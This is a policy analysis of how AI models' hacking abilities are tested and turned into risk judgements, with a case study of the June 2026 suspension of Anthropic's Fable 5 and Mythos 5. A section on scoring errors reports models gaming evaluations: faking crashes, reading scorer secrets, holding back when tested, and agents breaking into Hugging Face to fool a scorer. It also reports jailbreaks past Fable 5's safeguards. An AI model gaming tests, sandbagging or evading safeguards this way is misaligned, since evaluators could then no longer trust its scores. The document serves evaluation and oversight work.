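The 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Werner (2025), in *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. The Cybench scores come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Much of the coverage, like that headline, was about the models' own security rather than their hacking ability. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. Later that year, CAISI tested another Chinese model,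 Kimi K2 Thinking, and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber.

CAISI changed the puzzles between 2025 and 2026, so DeepSeek's fall from 40% to 32% does not mean that its models got worse. The newer set consists of difficult challenges that CAISI selected from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. With 285 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Opus 4.6, so the gap between them is real. The margin for DeepSeek V4 Pro should be wider because the model attempted only a sample of the puzzles, and CAISI (2026) estimated its full score statistically.

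CAISI makes such estimates with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer different questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI then converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where 200 more points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 75% chance if it were rated 200 points higher.

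DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 points, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28, and Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, so its interval overlaps with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. These ratings cover five subjects, including cyber. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek trailed the best released American models by about eight months also covers all five, so it doesn't measure the gap in hacking ability alone.

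Others have directly measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like a closed model released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on those tasks and almost seven months behind on The Last Ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, combines several benchmarks and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. These results support a gap of roughly half a year, but they vary too much to support a more exact figure.

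CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a limited set of tests, because the way Kimi K3 was hosted restricted what the evaluators could run. The American average on ExploitBench was 76.2%, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced.

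Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench came entirely from credit for milestones before the last stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice. It reached that stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on 20 on average. The confidence interval for Kimi K3's success rate at that stage is 0% to about 9%, which is strong evidence that it trails the American models.

The range result was less reassuring, because Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. This means it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. The most capable closed models completed the range six and seven times out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

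The assessment also gives Kimi K3 an overall cyber rating based on ExploitBench alone, so the rating's uncertainty interval is wider than other models'. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it accounts for the small number of tasks but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploiting browser flaws compared with other kinds of hacking. The assessment appears to be the last evaluation of hacking ability that CAISI released before it stopped publishing them.

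### Why a score can be wrong

Most mistakes in testing make a model look weaker than it is, and a common one is giving it poor tools. A model attacks through software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work, and Lee and Brumley measured how much this software matters. GPT-5.5 completed no exploits in their standard set-up but completed one in OpenAI's own coding tool, where the average run cost $10 instead of $51. Automatic hints during the test raised the number of flaws that gave GPT-5.5 some control from 13 to 22. The same hints cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. IAPS notes that smaller models from as early as late 2024 completed some ranges with suitable tools.

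A reader has reason to suspect weak hacking tools if the report doesn't describe them, or if the developer scores much higher on the same test. CAISI checked its installation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing the company's published score on a set of science questions. That check would catch a faulty installation, but not weak hacking tools.

Testers can also stop too early. In AISI's range tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A budget looks too small if scores are still rising at the end, or if a large share of runs ended only because they hit the limit. On ExploitBench, models got stuck at many different points before their 300 turns ran out, so more turns would probably not have helped much. AISI did a similar check on its short tasks, and each open-weight model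 still matched the same closed models after the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. CAISI gave models only 1 million tokens for its hard puzzles. It weights tokens differently, so its limit isn't directly comparable with AISI's, but its scores may well be low as a result.

The kind of limit a test sets can favour one model over another. ExploitGym gave every model two hours, in which some took about eight times as many turns as others. A spending limit helps cheap models. AISI calculated that 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. XBOW found that cheaper models can now overtake a frontier model if they get more time, which a test with equal token limits would miss.

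Leaked tasks, by contrast, make a model look better than it is. If a puzzle and its solution were online when the developer trained the model, the model may have memorized the answer. A sign of this is that the model does much better on public tasks than on private or recent ones of similar difficulty. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Leaks could explain part of this difference, but DeepSeek may also have picked tests that suited its model. CAISI avoided that suspicion by committing to its tests before it saw the results. But its hacking puzzles come from an open teaching platform, and ExploitBench's tasks are free to download, so future models may have been trained on both.

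Refusals can be mistaken for failures in a hacking test, making a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking, but a tester who left the safeguards on might conclude the reverse. Warning signs of this problem include a sudden drop in scores from one version of a model to the next and a report that doesn't mention refusals or the state of the safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. This may not have removed every refusal, because models also learn to refuse in training, so the American scores could still be slightly low.

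A model that recognises a test might hold back and score too low, or attack the scorer and score too high. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool a scorer. Lee and Brumley blocked two ways of cheating that turned up in early versions of ExploitBench: reading the scorer's secret values from the disk and faking a crash. They also search every run's records for signs of tampering. To detect a model that is holding back, testers can look in its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or present the same task as ordinary work and see whether the score changes. An outsider usually can't do either and has to ask whether the evaluators did. CAISI's published accounts of the DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 tests don't mention such a check.

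Finally, a test stops being useful when the best models pass all of it, because a perfect score doesn't show how much more they can do. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by September 2026. The security company MindFort says that test covers 20 flaws, not 41, so the score may not be comparable with those in CAISI's assessment. In a separate test on more recent flaws, the same model found two zero-days by itself.

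A test is saturated when several leading models score at or near 100%. Zero Energy, which took five months to build, was saturated the first time AISI used it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that two models had beaten that trend by May. At that rate, a range can be out of date by the time it is finished.

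A saturated test can still be somewhat informative if testers record more than whether a model passes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but the older model's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about two and a half times as much as the newer one's. AISI's next version of the range will also have separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold in it.

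## How a test result becomes a judgement of risk

Once officials have a model's score, they have to decide whether to warn likely targets, ask the developer for changes or do nothing. They can't decide from the score alone, because risk also depends on safeguards, access and defences. They also have to consider what attackers can already do without the model and what defenders would lose if the government restricted it.

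### What officials have to add to a score

A refusal rate can make safeguards look stronger than they are, because an attacker can try again. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may close the account before the tenth. An assessor therefore needs to know how quickly the developer notices repeated attempts, as well as how often the model refuses.

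Jailbreaks also vary in seriousness. One that makes a model explain a single flaw is a smaller problem than one that makes it help with every hacking task, and the developer may be able to fix either within days. In a 2026 letter, five Democratic senators asked how officials would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk" (reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Executive Order 14409 contains no criteria for making these distinctions.

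Officials next need to establish who gets access. If only vetted security teams can use the model, the main dangers are a dishonest employee and a stolen password. If anyone can open an account, jailbreaks matter much more. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the safeguards. A judgement made for one kind of release doesn't apply to another, so officials should reassess the risk whenever the developer widens access.

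Officials also have to judge a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to the tools attackers already have. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, an Amazon report on Fable 5 persuaded the administration to impose export controls, but older Claude models and Chinese open-source models could already do what the report described. If so, taking Fable 5 away did little to hinder attackers. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar argument to the government in June, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits but "not uniquely good". This argument is more convincing for finding flaws than for exploiting them, since Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

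An assessor who considers only marginal risk can miss a gradual increase. If every new model makes attackers 10% more successful than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but after seven releases attackers are almost twice as successful. The assessor can guard against this by also comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date, such as the start of 2026.

How much risk a model adds by speeding up exploit writing depends on how fast defenders patch. Suppose many hospitals use software with a flaw. Half of them install the patch within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30 days, and so on. If an exploit arrives after 23 days, the average delay in 2025, about 59 of every 100 hospitals are still exposed. If it arrives after 20 hours, the average by April 2026, 98 are still exposed. A model that cut the delay from 20 hours to two would expose fewer than two more. In this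 example, the extra speed adds little risk now, though it would have added much more in 2025. The model could still let many more people carry out the attack.

Restricting a model also takes it away from defenders, and test scores show little about what they would lose. Only one of the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected for its June review of Mythos is explicitly about defence. It has models turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. Officials have to learn the rest from users, whose experience varies. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. But in curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. A restriction may therefore matter little to the maintainers of well-checked software but a lot to a hospital with old,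 neglected systems.

### The classified benchmark and its threshold

The executive order leaves nearly all of this out of the designation. A model becomes a covered frontier model because of its "advanced cyber capabilities", so the strength of its safeguards would not affect whether it is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as directing agencies to assess both defensive and offensive uses of AI, but the order's paragraph on the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them.

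The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the benchmark, the threshold and the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was ready, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The announcement was about the framework, so it is weak evidence that the agencies had also finished the benchmark. By 13 October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

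| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What does the benchmark measure? | "Advanced cyber capabilities"; the tasks are secret |
| Is it finished? | Due by 1 August 2026; completion not confirmed |
| How many tasks and attempts does it have? | Unknown |
| Do testers turn the safeguards off? | Unknown |
| Is there one score or several? | Unknown |
| Where is the threshold? | Unknown |
| Does the threshold rise as models improve? | Unknown; the order tells the agencies to "maintain" the process |
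| Who learns the results? | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Which models has the NSA's director designated? | Unknown |

Whether the threshold rises over time may matter more than its starting level. Recent estimates put open-weight models roughly half a year behind closed ones in hacking ability. If only the best closed model passes a fixed threshold today, open-weight models will probably pass it by the middle of 2027. By then the designation would cover nearly every new frontier model and would no longer help the agencies choose which ones to test closely.

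A threshold that rises with the best models would keep the number of covered models small. But a model could then fall below it because its rivals had improved, even if the hospitals it could break into were no better defended. To avoid covering too many models or missing dangerous ones, the agencies could tie the threshold to the targets. For instance, they could test whether a model can take over a network with the defences of a typical regional hospital, and raise the threshold only when such hospitals became harder to attack. According to leaks, the voluntary framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, which suggests a standard that moves with the best models, though the threshold itself may work differently.

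### How often a threshold gives the wrong answer

Even a well-chosen threshold will misclassify some models, because a test is only a sample of what a model can do. Imagine a benchmark of 50 tasks on which a model counts as covered if it passes at least 25. The agencies want to catch models that would pass half or more of all tasks of this kind. Call the share that a model would pass in the long run its true rate, p. If the tasks are independent, the chance of exactly x passes on n tasks is:

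C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x tasks from n. The probability that the model reaches the line is the sum of the chances for 25 passes or more. A model with a true rate of 45% should stay below the line but has a 28% chance of reaching it by luck, while a model with a true rate of 55% should be covered but has a 20% chance of falling short.

| Test | Model at 45% reaches the line by luck | Model at 55% falls short by bad luck |
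|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, line at 25 passes | 28% | 20% |
| 50 tasks, line at 22 passes | 61% | 4% |
| 400 tasks, line at 200 passes | 2.5% | 2% |

Lowering the line to 22 passes flags nearly all the models at 55%, but also most of those at 45%. Only a longer test reduces both kinds of error. An average run of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $204. At that price, one attempt at each of 400 tasks would cost about $82,000, compared with about $10,000 for 50. Even CAISI could afford the longer test for a few models a year. Writing 350 more secret tasks and keeping them up to date would probably be harder. The agencies could save effort by giving every model the first 50 tasks and using the rest only for models that score near the line.

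Adding tasks doesn't correct a faulty test. If poor tools lower a model's measured success rate to 45% when its true rate is 55%, the 400-task test will miss it 97.5% of the time, while the 50-task test would catch it by luck 28% of the time. Adding tasks also helps less if many of the 400 are variations on the same few flaws, since a model that fails one will tend to fail the others.

Retesting can also lead to a wrong result. The order lets developers ask about models under development and doesn't limit how often. A model that succeeds on 55% of tasks on average has a 20% chance of missing designation on one 50-task test, but a 35% chance of missing it at least once if it is tested twice, with fresh tasks each time. The agencies should therefore decide before the first test whether a later result replaces the earlier one or is combined with it.

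### Which error costs more

If a model is wrongly designated, its developer may agree to wait up to 30 days before giving it to partners, which also delays customers. Government testers also spend weeks testing a model that didn't need it. But the developer can refuse to take part, and may gain from a designation. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that engaging early could help a company shape the network of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies.

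Missing a dangerous model mostly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital that has to shut down its systems. That harm could be far greater than the harm from a month's delay. If officials think a miss would do k times as much harm as a wrong designation, they should designate a model whenever the chance that it belongs above the threshold is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + k). If k is 9, they should designate whenever that chance is over 10%. On a 50-task test, even the line at 22 passes might then be too high.

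This reasoning holds only while a designation leads to nothing more than extra testing. If officials use the same score to block a model, a mistake takes a useful tool away from every defender. The government itself lost such a tool in June, when the NSA's red teams lost Mythos 5. The five senators add that customers and allies who cannot predict whether they will keep access to American models may switch to Chinese ones. That effect is harder to measure and would depend on how often the government intervened. The order provides for only one threshold, but the agencies should set a low threshold for closer examination and require much stronger evidence, including evidence about safeguards and marginal risk, before they restrict a model.

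### Senator Warner's account of the NSA exercise

Most people learn about a classified test, if at all, from an official's summary. On 11 June 2026, for example, Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing at the time for mandatory testing before release.

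The Senate Banking Committee's official hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, who came from a technology trade association, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now. Nobody from the NSA testified, so the remark was a second-hand account that no witness could confirm or correct.

The claim changed as it spread. The Economist quoted Warner accurately in an article about the ban on Anthropic's models. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* then placed the remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing and changed "our classified systems" to systems managed by the NSA and Cyber Command. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* also described the systems as the NSA's, though it explained that the break-in was part of a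 controlled test. On social media the story became "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, responded that it would be a mistake to read the quote literally and that the article should have included caveats. He later added that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood General Rudd, who had used the words about hours and weeks to describe a red-team test of internal networks.

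On 23 June the Associated Press published another account, from an unnamed official, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Officials also told the reporters Dustin Volz and Julian E. Barnes that the NSA's analysts had begun inside classified systems with no connection to the internet, conditions that an adversary would be extremely unlikely to reproduce.

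Warner's version therefore left out most of the difficulty of a real attack. An outsider would first have to get into a network cut off from the internet, which the analysts did not have to do. They would also have to turn the flaws into working exploits without being noticed. "Mythos broke in" also suggests that the model acted alone, but skilled analysts were using it as a tool.

The remaining finding is still serious. A red team using Mythos found flaws within hours in some of the government's most carefully protected systems, and a spy or disloyal employee who already had access to such a network might be able to do the same. The speed is the best-supported part of Warner's claim, because both unnamed officials' accounts include it. Nothing in the later accounts supports "almost all", and there are no figures for how long the same analysts would have needed without the model. The corrections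 also deserve some caution, because they come from anonymous officials with an obvious reason to play down weaknesses in classified networks.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, the day before the Associated Press story, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says the agencies expect frontier models to exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The NSA's cybersecurity director, David Imbordino, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, were among those who signed it.

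The statement names no model, test or target, and does not explain what the industry expected. News outlets interpreted it differently. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that advanced hacking models would be publicly available within months. *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, an AFP story published by CBS News, described the models as outsmarting existing security know-how. The statement's sentence about the timeline contains neither claim.

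CyberScoop also observed that the agencies did not cite secret sources, and that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months. The NSA's results with Mythos may have influenced the statement, but outsiders cannot tell. The signatures are evidence that six senior officials were worried, and they deserve some weight because some of those officials see intelligence that the public does not, but they don't help in judging how large the danger is.

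The prediction has held up reasonably well, as far as anyone can test it. OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6 Sol four days after the statement, and by early December two newer OpenAI models had completed the Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to complete.

The practical advice depends much less on the evidence behind the warning. The agencies told organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need outside connections, replace unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. All of this would be worthwhile even if models stopped improving. In the hospital example, if half of the hospitals installed a patch within one day instead of 30, 56 in 100 would be exposed to an exploit that arrived after 20 hours, instead of 98. Because so many would still be exposed, the agencies also want fewer systems within an attacker's reach.

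### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* on the day Warner spoke. It used only public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

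The review also explains why sceptics had thought the two models were equal. Some had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a stronger version in April. Others relied on benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a gap between them.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing's credits had probably also paid for a much bigger search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this work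 probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

The index has weaknesses of its own. Many of the scores come from the developers, and they aren't all calculated the same way. Most benchmarks use the average of single attempts, but OpenAI counts a success on its cyber ranges if any of 16 attempts works. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests, because not every flaw in them is exploitable. It lists these choices in an appendix, so a reader who disagrees with one can work out its effect.

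Officials can use the seven months as a rough measure of how long Mythos Preview's marginal risk would last. If progress had stayed on trend, other closed models would have caught up around November 2026. CyberScoop puts open-source models six to eight months behind the leading companies. If they follow the same trend at that distance, they would need 13 to 15 months to match Mythos Preview, so defenders would have until about mid-2027 to fix the flaws it can exploit. Within the confidence interval, that date could be up to four months earlier or six months later, and faster progress would also bring it forward.

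### What a claim needs before an outsider can weigh it

An outsider can learn much more from AISI's modest result on Mythos Preview than from Warner's dramatic one, because AISI disclosed the conditions of its test.

| Claim | Target | Starting access | Human help | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, 11 June | "Almost all" classified systems | Not given | Not given | Hours |
| Official quoted by Finley, 23 June | Highly sensitive government systems; number not given | Not given | Intelligence agencies and Anthropic ran the tests; details not given | Hours to find flaws; time to exploit them not given |
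| NSA and allied agencies, 22 June | None | None | None | "Months" until models exceed expectations |
| AISI, April | Simulated company network with no active defenders | Already on the network | None during the attack | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt; 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |

The target matters because a flaw in a classified system could be in a neglected test server or in a system that controls weapons. Starting access determines which attackers the result applies to. A test that begins with an administrator's password shows much less about the risk from criminals on the internet than about the risk from disloyal employees. If experts guided the model at each step, the result shows what a skilled team can do with it, but very little about what a beginner could do. The time taken is hard to interpret without a comparison. A result "within hours" is alarming if the same team used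 to need weeks, but not if it used to need an afternoon.

An agency could supply all of this without naming a system or describing a flaw. An invented example might read, "Three analysts with ordinary user accounts on a copy of a military supply network used Mythos Preview to find two serious flaws in six hours. A similar team without Mythos Preview needed nine days. Neither team tried to exploit the flaws."

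## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, three days after their release. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The case went through every step of an assessment in about three weeks, and the people involved publicly disagreed about most of them.

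| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm; both models are offline by about 10 pm |
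| 14 June | Security specialists publish an open letter against the controls |
| 16 June | The first talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### What the government knew before the release

The US government had a chance to test Fable 5 before its public release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, Britain's AISI, private companies and its own staff as testers of the safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours testing, and none found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking tasks at once. Anthropic does not name the US agency or give its share of the hours. It was most likely CAISI, which had an agreement to test Anthropic's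 models before release.

According to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company also told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object. The lack of objection is weak evidence that Commerce tested the model and found nothing wrong, because the testers may have had concerns that never reached anyone with the power to act. The account also comes from the company's side, and the government has not published its test results.

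Nobody in government had a clear duty to object, either. The executive order was a week old, and the classified benchmark, the threshold and the voluntary framework were not due until August. Officials told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. There was therefore no published standard for Anthropic to meet, or for the government to cite when it later decided that the company had fallen short.

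### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day.

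*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), includes a different account from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If that is right, the government was at least trying to check the model after its release, and did not learn of the problem only because Jassy happened to mention it.

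It is also unclear how many companies had found a problem. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and FOX Business reports that these companies had also found a workaround. If all six companies found it independently within three days, that would suggest attackers could find it too. But if the other five called because they had heard about Amazon's result, their calls would add no evidence of this.

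Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to want Anthropic's models shut down, so officials had good grounds to take the warning seriously. They still needed to find out how much the jailbreak let an attacker do.

Amazon's paper is not public, as TechCrunch reported in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Anthropic shared it with Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model. Some was open-source code with known flaws, and some was new code with flaws they had planted.

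This was a sensible design because it could show how much the jailbreak gave an attacker: very little if Fable 5 did no better than Opus once past its safeguards, but the very capabilities the safeguards were meant to protect if it did as well as Mythos. Each model's scores would resolve much of the later dispute, but they have not been published.

### The day before the letter

On Friday morning, Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials to discuss the model, according to Cai and Haslett. Cairncross and Bessent also spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. None of these officials runs a testing team, so they needed someone else to check whether Amazon was right.

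The NSA may have checked Amazon's findings. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the agency to do so, and that the agency concluded the safeguards could indeed be removed. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention such a check in their detailed accounts of the week. If the check happened, the NSA had about a day to do it. The agency already knew a lot about the underlying capability from the red-team exercise that Senator Warner described on 11 June, but that exercise did not test Fable 5's safeguards.

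The NSA also seems to have decided in favour of export controls before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The company named in other reports said there was no basis for this, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the directive may have been ready in advance.

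The letter's scope fits this account, since it covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Mythos 5's users already had a version with fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak, so Amazon's finding doesn't explain why Commerce restricted that model. Concern about which foreign organisations had access would explain it. The letter was probably a response to both the finding and the foreign access. Testing could help assess the finding, but deciding whether to trust a foreign telecommunications company is a job for intelligence analysts.

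### What an "is informed" letter is

Exporters normally work out from published rules whether a product needs a licence. With an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something those rules may not cover. BIS can act within hours, without first writing a general rule.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. It required the company to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covering foreign nationals caused the shutdown. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Customer accounts don't show nationality, and the R Street Institute points out that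 a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location, also defeats attempts to sort customers by country.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on letters that impose a licence requirement (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments could have had a say if Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a British bank, but they had no formal say in the decision to require one.

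Treasury and White House officials had discussed the decision that morning, so it was not Commerce's alone. But a formal review would have required other departments to state a position, and might have left a record of who objected and why. It might also have alerted the Defense Department that its NSA analysts were about to lose access to Mythos 5.

The legal basis is less certain than Kessler's answer suggests. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) states that they understood Commerce to have used section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. That section covers an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use", which broadly means use in support of certain foreign military intelligence services. If they were right, Commerce needed evidence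 about who might use the model, as well as about what it could do. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. That is plausible, but it would apply to any model with imperfect safeguards.

The four members also asked whether Commerce had followed the separate process, including public notice, that they say the law requires before the government controls an "emerging technology". Kessler's explanation about licence reviews doesn't cover this. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress and the agencies had not designed these powers for models that people use over the internet.

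R Street argues that the letter also imposed the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had ruled out ten days earlier. This describes the letter's effect fairly, but it is weaker as a legal argument because the order's ban does not cover export controls.

### Kessler's testimony about the evaluation

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler whether Jassy's warning had led to the letter. Kessler replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI.

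This is the most direct official statement about the basis for the decision, but it omits when the evaluation took place. If Kessler meant the testing before release, the government already knew of the risk on 9 June and still allowed the release. If CAISI evaluated the model after Amazon's warning, it had about a day. That would be enough to confirm that the jailbreak worked, especially if CAISI still had access to the model, but probably not to find out how many other hacking tasks the jailbreak made possible. "Evaluation" could also mean that officials read Amazon's report and judged the risk without anyone in government running the model.

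Kessler's answer is compatible with all of these, and also with a phone call having started the process, since a call can prompt an evaluation that then becomes the official reason. An aide could learn much more by asking CAISI when it did its evaluation and whether its testers had tried Amazon's method by then.

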